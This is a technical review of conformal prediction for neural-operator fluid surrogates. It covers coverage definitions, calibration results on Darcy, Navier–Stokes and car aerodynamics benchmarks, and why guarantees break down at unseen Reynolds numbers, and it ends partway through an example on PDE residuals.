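*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* shows that calibration improves coverage in a test on steady heat conduction. Without it, intervals of two standard deviations contained 77% of the true values for dropout and 52% for an ensemble of five FNOs, compared with the 95% expected if errors were Gaussian with the predicted standard deviations. Split conformal prediction with a target of 90% reached 88.9% with constant intervals and 89.1% with intervals scaled by dropout's uncertainty estimates. Both had the same average width, so the scaling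 made the intervals adaptive but not narrower on average. The paper attributes the shortfall from 90% to a term 1/(n + 1), which it subtracts from the guaranteed coverage, but that term belongs to the upper limit. With 100 test fields, the shortfall could be sampling variation.

### Points, shares of the domain and whole fields

A flow field contains thousands of values, and the guarantee depends on how the developer turns them into scores. A case counts as successful if the true field lies outside the prediction band over at most a share γ of the domain.

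| Coverage | Score | Guarantee for a new case |
|---|---|---|
| Per point | The scaled error at every grid point, pooled over all cases | On average, a share 1 − α of the points lies inside the band |
| Share of the domain | The scaled error that a share 1 − γ of the points in a case does not exceed | With probability 1 − α, at least a share 1 − γ of the points lies inside |
| Simultaneous | The largest scaled error in a case | With probability 1 − α, every point lies inside |

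Per-point coverage of 90% may mean that the band contains 90% of the points in every field, or that it contains nine out of ten fields completely and misses the tenth at every point.

Pooling can also overstate the number of exchangeable samples. The heat-conduction test had 200 calibration fields of 1,024 points, and the paper treats all 204,800 scores as exchangeable. Only the 200 fields are exchangeable, because the points in each field belong to the same flow. A proof for pooled scores has to allow for the band missing every point of a new field. This lowers the average share of points the band may miss on the calibration fields from 10% to (201 × 0.1 − 1)/200 = 9.55%. With 20 fields, the limit would be 5.5%.

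Simultaneous coverage of every point in a field requires much wider intervals. If σ were perfect and the errors were independent and Gaussian, a half-width of 1.64σ would contain 90% of the points. To contain all 40,960 points of a field with probability 90%, the half-width would have to be 4.7σ. Errors in real fields are correlated, which lowers the required half-width, but σ is never perfect, which raises it.

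A simultaneous band also yields a valid interval for drag. The interval's upper end comes from setting the pressure to its upper limit where higher pressure adds drag and to its lower limit where higher pressure reduces it. Reversing these choices gives the lower end. The interval is usually far too wide because real errors do not all push drag in the same direction. Calibrating directly on the drag error from each solved case avoids this problem.

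### The quantile neural operator

*Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification for Operator Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Ma, Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2024) applies conformal prediction to neural operators and guarantees coverage for a share of the domain. The method splits the solved cases into three sets. The first trains the surrogate, the second trains another neural operator, E, to estimate the size of the surrogate's error at each point, and the third calibrates a factor λ. The band is û ± λE, where û is the surrogate's prediction.

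The second operator trains on the quantile loss. For an actual error r, the loss at a point is

(1 − γ)(r − E) if r > E, and γ(E − r) otherwise

With γ = 0.1, the loss penalizes underestimating the error nine times as much as overestimating it by the same amount, so E settles near the 90th percentile of the error. Calibration then corrects E, because a network rarely learns a percentile exactly.

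The guarantee is meant for the continuous domain, while the data contain only m grid points. Ma and colleagues treat these points as a random sample and require a slightly larger share of them, 1 − γ + t, to lie inside the band. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the sampled share exceeds the true share by t or more is at most exp(−2mt²). They subtract this probability from the permitted failure rate α, so t must be larger than

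√( ln(1/α) / (2m) )

For α = 0.02, that is 0.3 percentage points on a 421 × 421 grid but 2.3 percentage points on a car surface with 3,586 points.

The tests covered Darcy flow, with 5,000 training cases, and surface pressure on cars, with 500. In 98% of cases, the band was meant to contain at least 98% of the points for Darcy flow and at least 96% for cars.

| Method | Darcy: cases that met the requirement | Darcy: mean band radius | Cars: cases that met the requirement | Cars: mean band radius |
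|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile operator | 98.6% | 0.00062 | 98.2% | 0.55 |
| Dropout | 99.4% | 0.00069 | 18.9% | 0.12 |
| Laplace approximation | 100% | 0.0345 | 94.6% | 1.95 |

On the cars, only the quantile operator met the target, but it was also the only one of the three methods that had been calibrated. The same calibration step would have brought dropout and Laplace close to the target too, though the width of their bands is unknown. The car results are therefore better evidence for calibration than for the learned error map. All the cars had the same Reynolds number, 5 million, and the same air speed.

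### From grid points to the continuous field

Stent and Boullé object that Hoeffding's inequality needs randomly placed points, whereas a standard FNO uses a regular grid. They drop the correction and instead guarantee coverage at a share of the grid points. This guarantee follows directly from the ranking argument. They compare the two rules on the same trained networks, with α = γ = 0.1.

On Darcy flow, the factor λ was 2.37 times larger under the older rule than under the new one on a 12 × 12 grid, and 1.16 times larger on an 84 × 84 grid. The formula for t explains this trend. On the coarse grid, t must exceed 8.9 percentage points, so the older rule requires about 99% of the points instead of 90%. On a 60 × 60 grid, about 98% of the test cases met the requirement under the older rule, against a target of 90%. Under the new rule, the share was close to 90%, and its spread over 3,000 random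 splits of the data matched the Beta distribution.

The results were similar for two-dimensional Navier–Stokes flow at one fixed viscosity, where an FNO predicted the vorticity ten time units ahead. The older rule's factor was 1.78 times larger on a 16 × 16 grid and 1.23 times larger on a 64 × 64 grid. The surrogate's relative error was about 13%, but coverage still matched the theory because the guarantee does not require an accurate surrogate.

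The new guarantee applies only to the calibration grid. When Stent and Boullé calibrated on a coarse Darcy grid and then ran the same networks on the finest one, no test case met the requirement, whichever rule or coarse grid they used. When they interpolated the coarse outputs instead, coverage was near zero for grids up to 42 × 42 and reached the target only from 84 × 84. The physical problem was the same throughout, so the finer grid alone invalidated the bands. The correction by Ma and colleagues, which is designed for this transfer, did not fix them.

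#### A ball around the whole function

Millard, Lindemann and Baheri (2025), in *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators*, use one number for the whole field, the relative L2 error, with each grid cell weighted by its volume. The prediction set is then a ball: every function within a distance τ of the prediction. To extend the guarantee from the grid to the continuous function, they assume that distances on the grid never shrink below a fixed fraction c₁ of the true distance:

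c₁ ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ on the grid

The ball of radius τ/c₁ then has the same coverage for the full function. In their experiments they set c₁ to 1, arguing that the grids are fine and the solutions smooth.

The assumption fails for structures smaller than the grid spacing. If a wave is zero at every grid point, its distance from the zero function is zero when measured on the grid, but the true distance is positive, so c₁ would have to be 0. This hardly matters for smooth Darcy solutions, but eddies in a flow at a high Reynolds number can be smaller than the grid spacing, and the calibration data would not reveal them.

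With a target of 90%, a threshold calibrated at a lower resolution and tested on a finer grid covered 87.8% of one-dimensional Darcy cases but only 19.9% of two-dimensional Poisson cases. Fitting a trend of the threshold τ against resolution and extrapolating it to the finer grid raised coverage to 90.9% and 74.9% respectively, but the extrapolated threshold has no coverage guarantee.

A ball-shaped prediction set also allows large local errors. An overall error of 2.3% could reach 73% of the typical field value if it were concentrated in a thousandth of the domain.

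Millard and colleagues calibrated a distance threshold of 0.023 on the first step of a Navier–Stokes forecast and applied it to every later step. The distance between the mean forecast and the solution grew from 0.014 at step 1 to 0.021 at step 5, and exceeded the threshold at step 6, when it reached 0.026. A user without the solution could have seen signs of trouble earlier, because the share of the model's random samples within the threshold of their own mean had already fallen from 98% at step 1 to 36% at step 5.

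The prediction ball's coverage guarantee fails for a rollout because the calibration scores come from single steps that start from exact states. If a developer rolls out every calibration case to the full length and scores the whole rollout, the scores are exchangeable again and the guarantee holds for rollouts of that length.

#### Bounds on the missing waves

Patel and Tewari (2026), in *Distribution-Free Robust Predict-Then-Optimize in Function Spaces*, add an explicit margin for what the grid misses. Their surrogate predicts the amplitudes of waves up to wave number N. They measure size with a Sobolev norm of order s, which weights the squared amplitude of wave number k by (1 + k²)^s, so fine structure counts more. A wave beyond N counts at least N^(2τ) times less in the norm of order s − τ than in the norm of order s (here τ is a whole number from 1 to s, not a threshold). If the squared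 norm of order s is at most B for the true solution, the missing waves therefore add at most B/N^(2τ), and

‖û − u‖² ≤ q + B N^(−2τ)

holds with probability at least 1 − α in the norm of order s − τ, for the complete function. With τ = 1, doubling N divides the margin by four.

The result assumes a periodic domain, exactly known inputs and a bound B that the developer can compute from each input. For elliptic equations, which describe steady problems such as Darcy flow, such a bound is known from classical theory. For a turbulent flow, B would have to allow for the smallest eddies, and the margin could easily be larger than the calibrated part.

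#### Sets of complete fields

Gray, Gopakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed prediction sets for functional surrogate models*, work on the grid but treat each error as a whole field. They compress each calibration error to a few numbers with a singular value decomposition, which finds the patterns that account for most of the error. They enclose these numbers in a zonotope, a box stretched and sheared by a linear map, and use conformal calibration to decide how far to shrink it. A separate box bounds the error that the compression discards. Mapping both back to the grid gives a set that contains the whole discretised solution with probability 1 − α.

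Unlike a band, the set accounts for how errors at different points vary together. Drag is a linear function of pressure and friction, so a user could compute its exact range over the set, and that interval would contain the true drag with at least the same probability. But the set has the same size and shape around every prediction, so it does not indicate which flows are harder to predict.

### Navier–Stokes with 800 training trajectories

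The quantile operator needs a separate set of solved cases to train its error network, which is a drawback when simulations are scarce. The two-FNO method from *Operator learning for the 2D incompressible Navier-Stokes equations* avoids this by training both networks on all the training data. The second network's labels have added Gaussian noise, at 5% of the data's standard deviation, and σ is the difference between the two predictions. The band should therefore be wider where a little noise in the training data changes the prediction.

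The experiment used 1,200 simulations on a periodic 64 × 64 grid, all at a viscosity of 0.00001. Each model received ten vorticity frames and predicted the next ten, or 40,960 values. Training used 800 simulations, calibration 200 and testing 200. The quantile operator had to split the 800 training simulations equally between its two networks. The score was the largest scaled error over all ten frames, so the target was simultaneous coverage of all the predicted values. The table gives the average half-width of the band, in units of vorticity.

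| Source of σ | Half-width for a 90% target | Half-width for a 98% target |
|---|---|---|
| Two FNOs | 3.29 | 4.17 |
| None (constant band) | 3.91 | 4.35 |
| Laplace approximation | 4.05 | 4.56 |
| Dropout | 6.88 | 10.29 |
| Quantile operator | 8.03 | 27.21 |

Averaged over 1,000 random divisions of the 400 calibration and test cases, every method's coverage was within 0.2 percentage points of its target. The band widths differed greatly, and three of the four uncertainty estimates gave wider bands than using no estimate. The quantile operator was at a disadvantage because each of its networks had half the data and because the test was stricter than the one it was designed for. Its own guarantee allows part of the domain to lie outside the band. At the 98% target, q is the fourth largest of 200 scores, so the width depends on the four worst calibration cases.

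The two FNOs give a band 16% narrower than a constant band at the 90% target and 4% narrower at the 98% target, but the gain varies with the training run. At the 96% target, the constant band has a half-width of 4.19. The two FNOs have a half-width of 3.79 in the main comparison (10% narrower) and 3.41 in a separate test of noise levels (19% narrower), even though the noise level is the same.

The raw disagreement between the two networks cannot be used directly as σ. At some points the networks happen to agree almost exactly, so σ is nearly zero and the scaled error becomes huge. Because the score is the largest scaled error in the field, one such point determines it. The method therefore averages the disagreement over a 15 × 15 window and sets a lower limit on σ. Without the averaging, the half-width at the 96% target rose from 3.8 to 84, and without either step it rose to about 200,000.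 Coverage stayed near the target throughout, which shows that valid bands can be too wide to be useful.

### Drag and surface fields on cars

*Multi-Granularity Conformal Prediction for Reliable Neural-Operator Automotive Aerodynamic Surrogates* (Jia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calibrated drag and surface fields separately on DrivAerML, a dataset of high-fidelity simulations of variants of one car design. It used 400 cars for training and calibration and 50 for testing, with a target of 90% coverage.

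For drag, a network based on the GeoTransolver surrogate predicts the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Calibration measures how far the true drag falls below the 5th percentile or above the 95th, takes the 95% conformal quantile of each distance, and moves the two limits outward, never inward, by these amounts. On average over five divisions of the data, the raw intervals contained the drag of 82% of the test cars and the calibrated intervals 88%. The mean width grew from 0.0187 to 0.0212, which is about ±4% of a typical drag coefficient of 0.285. With 50 test cars, sampling alone gives the coverage a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, so 88% is consistent with the 90% target.

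The surrogate has a second output that estimates the size of its error in pressure and wall friction at each point. Jia and colleagues compared a constant band, a band scaled by this estimate and calibrated on pooled points, and a scaled band calibrated per car. The per-car score is the 90th percentile of the scaled errors on a car, so the band is meant to cover a set share of the domain, with α = γ = 0.1.

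| Quantity | Band | Points covered | Mean width relative to the constant band | Cars with less than 90% of points covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure | Constant | 90.3% | – | 19 of 50 |
| Pressure | Scaled, pooled points | 90.1% | −9% | 19 of 50 |
| Pressure | Scaled, per car | 92.7% | +3% | 4 of 50 |
| Streamwise friction | Constant | 90.4% | – | 12 of 50 |
| Streamwise friction | Scaled, pooled points | 90.3% | −13% | 16 of 50 |
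| Streamwise friction | Scaled, per car | 92.1% | −4% | 4 of 50 |

All the bands reach 90% coverage over the pooled points, but only per-car calibration limits how many cars fall below 90%. Its target allows about 5 of 50, and 3 or 4 fell below for each of the four surface quantities. For pressure, the per-car band was 13% wider than the scaled band calibrated on pooled points. That pooled band had the worst pressure outliers, with less than 85% of points covered on one car in twenty, compared with less than 88% for the constant band. When Jia and colleagues replaced GeoTransolver with Transolver, per-car calibration cut the number of cars below 90% for pressure from 17 to 5.

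They also tried to calibrate without giving up training data. They trained four models, each on 300 of the 400 cars, scored every car with the model that had not seen it, and pooled the scores. They then trained a final model on all 400 cars and used the pooled scores for its bands. The final model had a pressure error of 5.4%, compared with 6.4% for the four that produced the scores, so the constant band was too wide and covered 92.9% of the points. The scaled band calibrated on pooled points covered 90.3% and was 23% narrower. This procedure worked well on the test cars, but the ranking argument no longer applies, because the calibration scores and the new car's score come from different models.

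## What is left of the conformal guarantee at an unseen Reynolds number?

The conformal guarantee holds only if the new flow could just as well have been one of the calibration flows. At a Reynolds number missing from the calibration set, the surrogate's error is often larger than every calibration error, so the coverage of a nominal 90% band can fall to zero. Proposed repairs reweight the calibration cases, bound the lost coverage, or adjust the bands as results arrive. Without solved flows at the new Reynolds number, these repairs give either infinite bands or no guarantee.

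### How a 90% band comes to cover 9%

Suppose that a surrogate's errors on familiar flows are Gaussian at each grid point, with a root mean square of 3% of the typical velocity. Calibration on many such flows gives a 90% band of ±1.645 × 3%, or ±4.9%. Suppose also that the error rises to 45% at ten times the Reynolds number, close to what Shi measured for the Fourier neural operator (FNO). The band's half-width is then 0.11 standard deviations of the error, and the band contains 9% of the points. If the score is instead the relative error of the whole field, coverage falls to zero, because every new flow has an error far above the threshold of 3–4%.

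The ranking argument behind the guarantee fails here because the new score takes last place every time.

Scaling the band by an uncertainty estimate σ helps only to the extent that σ grows with the error. The table continues the example, using the same σ for every flow in a group.

| Growth of σ when the error grows 15-fold | Half-width at the new Re | Coverage of the 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant band) | 4.9% | 9% |
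| 5-fold | 25% | 42% |
| 10-fold | 49% | 73% |
| 15-fold | 74% | 90% |

In the last row, the coverage is right because the uncertainty estimate was right. Conformal prediction contributed only the scale it set on familiar flows.

The lost coverage has a simple formula, which Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, use as their starting point. If F(q) is the share of scores at or below the threshold q, then

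lost coverage = F_calibration(q) − F_new(q)

The formula depends only on the scores, so an unfamiliar flow does not hurt coverage if the surrogate predicts it about as well as the familiar ones. PDE-JEPA's error on one set of flows rose only from 0.9% to 1.1% at unseen viscosities. If the errors were Gaussian, a constant 90% band would still have covered about 82% of the points. But the user cannot tell this case from Shi's in advance, because estimating F_new(q) requires solving some of the new flows.

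### Reweighting the calibration flows

If the new flows come from a different population than the calibration flows, the developer can give more weight to the calibration flows that resemble them. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues proposed this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. Each case with input x receives the weight

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_cal(x)

where p_new and p_cal are the probability densities of x in the two populations. Dividing by the sum over all the calibration cases and the new case turns the weights into shares. The new case's own score is unknown, so its share counts as an infinite score. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α. With equal weights this is the ordinary procedure. If the new case's share exceeds α, no finite score is large enough and the band is infinite.

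To see how quickly this happens as the Reynolds number changes, suppose that log₁₀ Re among the calibration flows is Gaussian, centred on Re 1,000 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so that about two-thirds of them lie between Re 560 and 1,780. Suppose also that the new flows have the same spread around a higher centre. The weights of the calibration flows average about 1 in a large sample, so a new flow of weight w gets a finite 90% band only if there are at least about 9w calibration flows.

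| Centre of the new flows | Weight of a new flow at the centre | Calibration flows needed |
|---|---|---|
| Re 3,160 | 7.4 | 67 |
| Re 10,000 | 2,981 | 27,000 |

If all the calibration flows have Re 1,000 and the new flow has Re 10,000, as in Shi's test, p_cal is zero at the new flow. The new flow's share of the weight is then 1, and the band is infinite however many calibration flows there are. An infinite band is correct, because the calibration data contain no information about the error at Re 10,000, but it doesn't help an engineer who needs a drag coefficient.

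Weighting also assumes that the same input leads to the same distribution of solutions in both populations. The governing equations ensure this if viscosity is part of the input. The assumption fails if the input is only a few vorticity frames, as in Shi's tests, because the same frames evolve differently at a lower viscosity.

### Matching inputs are not enough

*Breaking the Translation Equivariance Barrier* (Chin, 2026) studies chains of surrogates in which each takes the previous one's prediction as input. A theorem in the June 2026 version bounded the loss of coverage by the difference between the distributions of true and predicted inputs. Chin has since replaced the theorem, because there are counterexamples in which the two distributions are identical and coverage is arbitrarily poor.

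In a simple example of this, the input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In the calibration data the solution equals the input and the surrogate predicts it exactly, so every score is zero. In the new data the solution is minus the input. The inputs have the same distribution, but every prediction is off by 2 and coverage is zero. A monitor that compares only input distributions would not detect the change.

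The corrected theorem compares the joint distributions of inputs and solutions, and splits their difference into a part due to the inputs and a part proportional to the previous surrogate's error. The split requires the probability distribution of solutions to change gradually with the input. A deterministic solver does not meet this condition, because it gives each input a single solution with certainty, so if two slightly different inputs have different solutions, their distributions do not overlap. The split therefore gives no bound for a rollout of noise-free simulation data, where each state fully determines the next.

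Chin also measured the loss of coverage on a chain that predicts a temperature field and then the deformation it causes. The deformation bands covered 84.9% of cases when given the true temperatures, but 26.7% when given the surrogate's predicted temperatures. In an earlier test that added random noise of the same size as the surrogate's error, coverage fell by only 5.7 points. The real errors reduce coverage far more because they vary smoothly in space and cluster where the temperature model is weak. Testing the bands of a flow rollout by adding noise to the input could therefore also underestimate the loss of coverage.

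### Bounding the lost coverage

Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues proved in 2023 a bound that needs no assumption about the type of shift. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A distance of 0 means that the distributions are identical, and 1 that a single event separates them with certainty. The bound is

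coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of the whole data set and its distribution after the new case is swapped with calibration case i. The developer chooses weights wᵢ between 0 and 1 in advance, and w̃ᵢ is wᵢ divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights.

If the Reynolds number is part of the input and the new value never occurs in calibration, every dᵢ is 1, because swapping the new case with any calibration case is always detectable from the Reynolds numbers. The developer can remove the penalty by setting the weights to zero, but the new case's share of the total weight, 1/(Σwᵢ + 1), then exceeds α and the band is infinite. A finite 90% band requires weights that sum to at least 9, and with every dᵢ equal to 1 the bound then guarantees no coverage.

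A guarantee of zero does not mean that coverage is zero. The distance registers any difference between the populations, including differences with no effect on the surrogate's error. Xu and colleagues add that even the distance between the two distributions of scores ignores where they differ. If only the worst 5% of the errors grow, a 90% band loses nothing, though the distance may be as large as 0.05. They prefer the Wasserstein distance W, which for scores is the area between the two cumulative curves, and derive

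lost coverage ≤ √(2LW)

where L is the highest density of the calibration scores. On five of their six datasets, which cover traffic, epidemics and airfoil noise, W tracked the average lost coverage more closely than total variation did. As a bound it can be much looser. If Gaussian scores with a standard deviation of 0.5% move from a mean of 3.0% to 3.1%, a 90% band loses 4 points. Total variation between the scores limits the loss to 8 points, and the Wasserstein formula to 40.

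Their own method trains the surrogate with an added penalty on the Wasserstein distance and assumes that the new population is a mixture of the training populations in unknown proportions. If the training flows are at Re 1,000 and Re 4,000, a mixture of the two meets this assumption, but flows at Re 10,000 do not, and neither do flows at Re 2,000, even though 2,000 lies between the training values.

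### Why fine grids make the bound useless

Stiller, Schneider and Hüllermeier (2026) give the most detailed analysis of these repairs for flow-like problems in *Conformal Prediction for Time-Dependent PDEs*, where they study whether bands calibrated on solutions at one time stay valid at a later one. They prove that for the one-dimensional heat equation with a random Gaussian starting state, the distributions of the solution at any two different times have a total variation distance of 1, however close the times are.

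This happens because short waves decay much faster than long ones. On a rod of length 1, the heat equation multiplies the variance of the n-th sine wave by exp(−2(nπ)²δ) over a time δ. With δ = 0.0001, the longest wave loses 0.2% of its variance, but the hundredth keeps only about three billionths. A complete solution contains infinitely many waves, and the time can be identified with certainty from all of them together.

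The theorem also applies to changes in viscosity in the equation ∂u/∂t = ν ∂²u/∂x², because the solution depends on viscosity and time only through their product νt. Changing the viscosity at a fixed time is therefore the same as changing the time, so two populations of solutions at different viscosities are also at distance 1. The Navier–Stokes equations also contain a nonlinear term, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but there is little reason to expect that term to make the populations overlap.

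A computer stores only p grid values, which makes the distance smaller than 1. Stiller and colleagues calculate it for a simple drift, ∂u/∂t = c, where the p values start as independent Gaussian variables with standard deviation 1. If calibration and test are a time Δt apart, every value has moved by s = c Δt, and

d = 2Φ(s √(p/2)) − 1

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. For density-ratio weights, a typical new case weighs exp(ps²) times as much as a typical calibration case. The table uses a shift of s = 0.05, or one-twentieth of a standard deviation, and 99 calibration cases.

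| Grid | Distance d | Guaranteed coverage of a 90% band | New case's share of the weight | Weighted band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 (p = 64) | 0.22 | 68% | 1.2% | Finite |
| 64 × 64 (p = 4,096) | 0.98 | None | 99.6% | Infinite |

On the 64 × 64 grid, a finite weighted band would need about 250,000 calibration cases, even though the shift is tiny. A 90% band at a single grid point, placed around the old mean, would still contain 89.96% of the values. The requirement is so large because each point adds a little evidence of the drift, and over thousands of independent points that evidence becomes overwhelming. Bands that must contain the whole field can lose substantial coverage. In simulations of a larger drift, the coverage of unweighted bands fell steeply as the grid became finer.

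Neighbouring points in a real flow are not independent, so the effective p is smaller. As the grid becomes finer, the distance levels off below 1 if the starting fields and the drift are both smooth, but it still approaches 1 if the drift is rougher than the starting fields. A rise in Reynolds number probably causes the rougher kind of drift, because it adds energy to short waves that carried almost none in the calibration flows.

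Stiller and colleagues therefore advise predicting on the full grid but calibrating on a coarser one, or only on the part of the domain that matters. They used three of seven depth sensors for temperatures in Lake Maggiore, and nine smoothed pixels around the centre of a 256 × 256 microscope image. The equivalent for a car would be bands for a few pressure values or for drag alone. This advice suits small shifts, because calibrating on large structures does not help if the surrogate gets them wrong, as all of Shi's models did after ten steps at Re 10,000.

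### Where exact weights exist

Stiller and colleagues identify one setting in which weighting gives a guarantee at every later time, namely a linear equation with Gaussian starting states. A standard numerical scheme then advances the state by u → Au + b, with a fixed matrix A and vector b. This keeps the distribution Gaussian, with a mean and covariance that the developer can compute, so the density ratio has an exact formula. The result extends to some other starting distributions, including the heavy-tailed Cauchy.

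The test equation was ∂u/∂t = a ∂²u/∂x² + b ∂u/∂x + cu, where a is negative. This is diffusion run backwards, so fine structure grows with time. The surrogate was an FNO on 48 grid points, and a band counted as correct only if it contained all 48 values. At every step, each method was calibrated on 5,000 solutions and tested on 1,000 cases one step later. The table gives coverage for the fastest-growing setting (a = −0.01, b = −0.5, c = 0.5), with a target of 90%.

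| Method | Step 1 | Step 10 | Step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | 91% | 84% | 59% |
| Weights learned by a classifier | 90% | 83% | 59% |
| Calibration on similar cases (LSCI) | 97% | 80% | 66% |
| Adaptive online method (DtACI) | 91% | 70% | 32% |
| Gaussian weights | 92% | 91% | 93% |

Ordinary conformal prediction lost a third of its coverage although its calibration data were only one step old. The Gaussian weights kept the coverage by returning infinite bands for 7% of the cases at step 10 and 12% at step 20. These weights were inexact because the method estimates the mean and covariance from samples, and coverage fell to 86% in one slower-growing setting. Learned weights did no better than no weights. This matters for turbulence because no formula for the density exists, so a developer would have to learn the density ratio from data.

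The problem looked less severe in many of the other settings. When solutions smooth out over time, errors shrink and every method's coverage exceeds its target, which hides the problem. A test at a lower Reynolds number than the calibration data can look reassuring for the same reason.

The guarantee no longer holds when the equation is nonlinear. When Stiller and colleagues added a term −γu³ to the equation, the Gaussian weights still gave the target coverage in one setting but covered only about half of the cases in another. The Navier–Stokes equations are also nonlinear, because of the term (u · ∇)u, so exact weights are not available for them.

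### Adjusting the bands as results arrive

Adaptive methods give up the guarantee for each case and aim for the right coverage on average over time. The original rule, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, changes the working miss rate after every case:

next αₜ = αₜ + g (α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the band missed the solution and 0 if it contained it, and g is a step size. A miss lowers αₜ, which widens the next band.

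At an unseen Reynolds number, this rule can reach its target coverage without producing a useful band. With 99 calibration scores near 3%, new errors near 45%, a target of 90% and g = 0.02, the first six bands miss and push αₜ from 0.1 to −0.008, where the band becomes infinite. Each infinite band contains the solution and raises αₜ by 0.002. After nine of them the band is finite again, and it misses. This cycle of nine infinite bands and one miss then repeats, and coverage over each cycle is exactly 90%.

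Adding each new score to the calibration set would fix the bands after a few cases, but this amounts to calibrating at the new Reynolds number. Either way, someone must solve every case to find out whether the band missed. Weather forecasters can wait and observe the outcome, but a designer would have to run the solver that the surrogate was meant to avoid. DtACI, the version in the table above, runs eight step sizes in parallel, but its coverage still fell to 32% because 20 steps gave it too little time to adapt.

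### Valid bands "out of distribution"

These results seem to contradict *Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Models using Conformal Prediction* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2024), which reports guaranteed error bars even outside the training distribution. In one test on the standard vorticity benchmark, an FNO trained on flows with a viscosity of 0.001 predicted flows with a viscosity of 0.0001, the same tenfold step as Shi's. The raw two-standard-deviation bands from Monte Carlo dropout contained 7.5% of the true values. After calibration, the bands contained about 90%.

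The results agree because the calibration flows in this test also had a viscosity of 0.0001. Calibration and test flows came from the same population, so the ranking argument, which does not depend on the training data, applied in full. The test flows were "out of distribution" only relative to the training data. Gopakumar and colleagues state that the calibration and prediction regimes must be exchangeable.

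They followed the same procedure on a one-dimensional convection–diffusion equation, training a U-Net on flow speeds of 0.1 to 0.5, then calibrating and testing it on speeds of 0.5 to 1.0 with weaker diffusion. Bands from networks that predict quantiles covered 26% of the values before calibration and 93% after. They did the same on a wave equation with the wave speed halved, where calibration raised the coverage of dropout's bands for an FNO from 33% to 90%.

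Calibrating at the new Reynolds number fits the width of the band to the errors there, but it does not improve the prediction. The simulations used for calibration could instead be used to retrain the surrogate. Training OmniFluids on ten simulations at Re 8,000 cut its error from 30% to 21%. Calibrating on those ten would have left the error at 30% and made the band wide enough to reflect it. Using the same ten for both breaks the guarantee, because a network's errors are smaller on flows it has just trained on than on new ones.

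Gopakumar and colleagues reused fine-tuning data for calibration in a test on plasma flows, reasoning that the data came from the regime of interest. Coverage was 89.8% against a target of 90%, because the network predicted new cases about as accurately as its training cases. A network fine-tuned on only ten flows could fit them almost exactly, and a band calibrated on those same flows would then be far too narrow.

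### One threshold for each regime

In *Stratified Conformal Prediction for Neural Fluid Surrogates*, Farhad, Ekra and colleagues tested an FNO with separate calibration for each regime on two standard flows, one in a square cavity with a moving lid and one past a cylinder. They sorted the cases into Re below 1,000, Re above 1,000, and a group with constant Re and varying boundary conditions. The conformal score was the average residual of the steady momentum equations, and the target coverage was 90%.

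| Flow | Group | Calibration cases | Coverage with one global threshold | Coverage with its own threshold | Own threshold relative to the global one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavity | Re below 1,000 | 235 | 100% | 89.7% | −89% |
| Cavity | Varying boundary conditions | 348 | 68.1% | 90.4% | +5% |
| Cavity | Re above 1,000 | 417 | 100% | 89.5% | −86% |
| Cylinder | Re below 1,000 | 285 | 100% | 87.6% | −99.7% |
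| Cylinder | Varying boundary conditions | 1,425 | 85.8% | 89.8% | +5% |
| Cylinder | Re above 1,000 | 290 | 100% | 92.0% | −99.7% |

The global threshold covers about 90% of all cases by covering every case in two groups and too few in the third. A separate threshold for each group fixes this, and for the cylinder these thresholds are about 300 times lower in the two groups sorted by Re. The difficult group is the one with varying boundary conditions, so the Reynolds number did not separate easy cases from hard ones here. When Farhad and colleagues merged that group with the other cavity cases below Re 2,000, the threshold rose from 400 to 3,627, far higher than necessary for the steady low-Re flows.

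Coverage in this table means that the residual of a new prediction, which the developer can compute without a solution, stays below the threshold. It does not mean that a band contains the true field. A later stage of the same study uses true errors and a band that widens where the vorticity is high. It counts a case as covered if at least 95% of its grid points lie inside the band. On the cylinder, the average width fell from 0.296 for a constant global band to 0.045 below Re 1,000 and 0.065 above it, with coverage of 93% and 91%. Part of this reduction comes from the vorticity scaling and part from the separate thresholds.

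Every group needs its own solved cases, at least nine for a 90% band. With only nine, the threshold is the largest of the nine errors, and by the Beta distribution that Stent and Boullé derived, 13% of such calibration sets give a true coverage below 80%. With 50 cases, the standard deviation of the coverage is still 4 percentage points. A group with no solved cases has an infinite threshold, which is also what weighting gives.

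A user may not notice that a flow belongs to such an empty group. The bin for "Re above 1,000" has no upper limit, so a cylinder flow at Re 100,000 would get that bin's threshold, which is nearly the lowest in the study. Ending each bin at the highest Reynolds number among its calibration cases prevents this. The guarantee is still an average over each bin, so coverage near the upper end, where errors are often largest, can be well below 90%.

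## Can the governing equations show when a prediction is wrong?

The Navier–Stokes equations hold at every Reynolds number, so a user can check a prediction against them even without solved flows at that Reynolds number. Substituting the predicted field into the equations gives the PDE residual, which is zero for an exact solution. In several tests on airfoils and other shapes, predictions with larger residuals tended to have larger errors. But no fixed rule converts a residual into an error, and the correlation probably weakens as the Reynolds number rises.

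### Computing the residual on a grid

For a steady two-dimensional flow with velocity components u and v, and with p now standing for pressure divided by density, the residuals of volume conservation and of momentum in the x direction are

r_c = ∂u/∂x + ∂v/∂y

r_x = u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y + ∂p/∂x − ν∇²u

and r_y has the same form for v. A surrogate returns values only at grid points, so each derivative becomes a difference between neighbouring values a distance h away:

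∂u/∂x ≈ (u_right − u_left) / (2h)

∇²u ≈ (u_right + u_left + u_above + u_below − 4u) / h²

Suppose that h is 0.1 and that the true velocities around a point are u = 1.02 on the right, u = 0.98 on the left, v = −0.02 above and v = 0.02 below. Then

r_c = (1.02 − 0.98)/0.2 + (−0.02 − 0.02)/0.2 = 0

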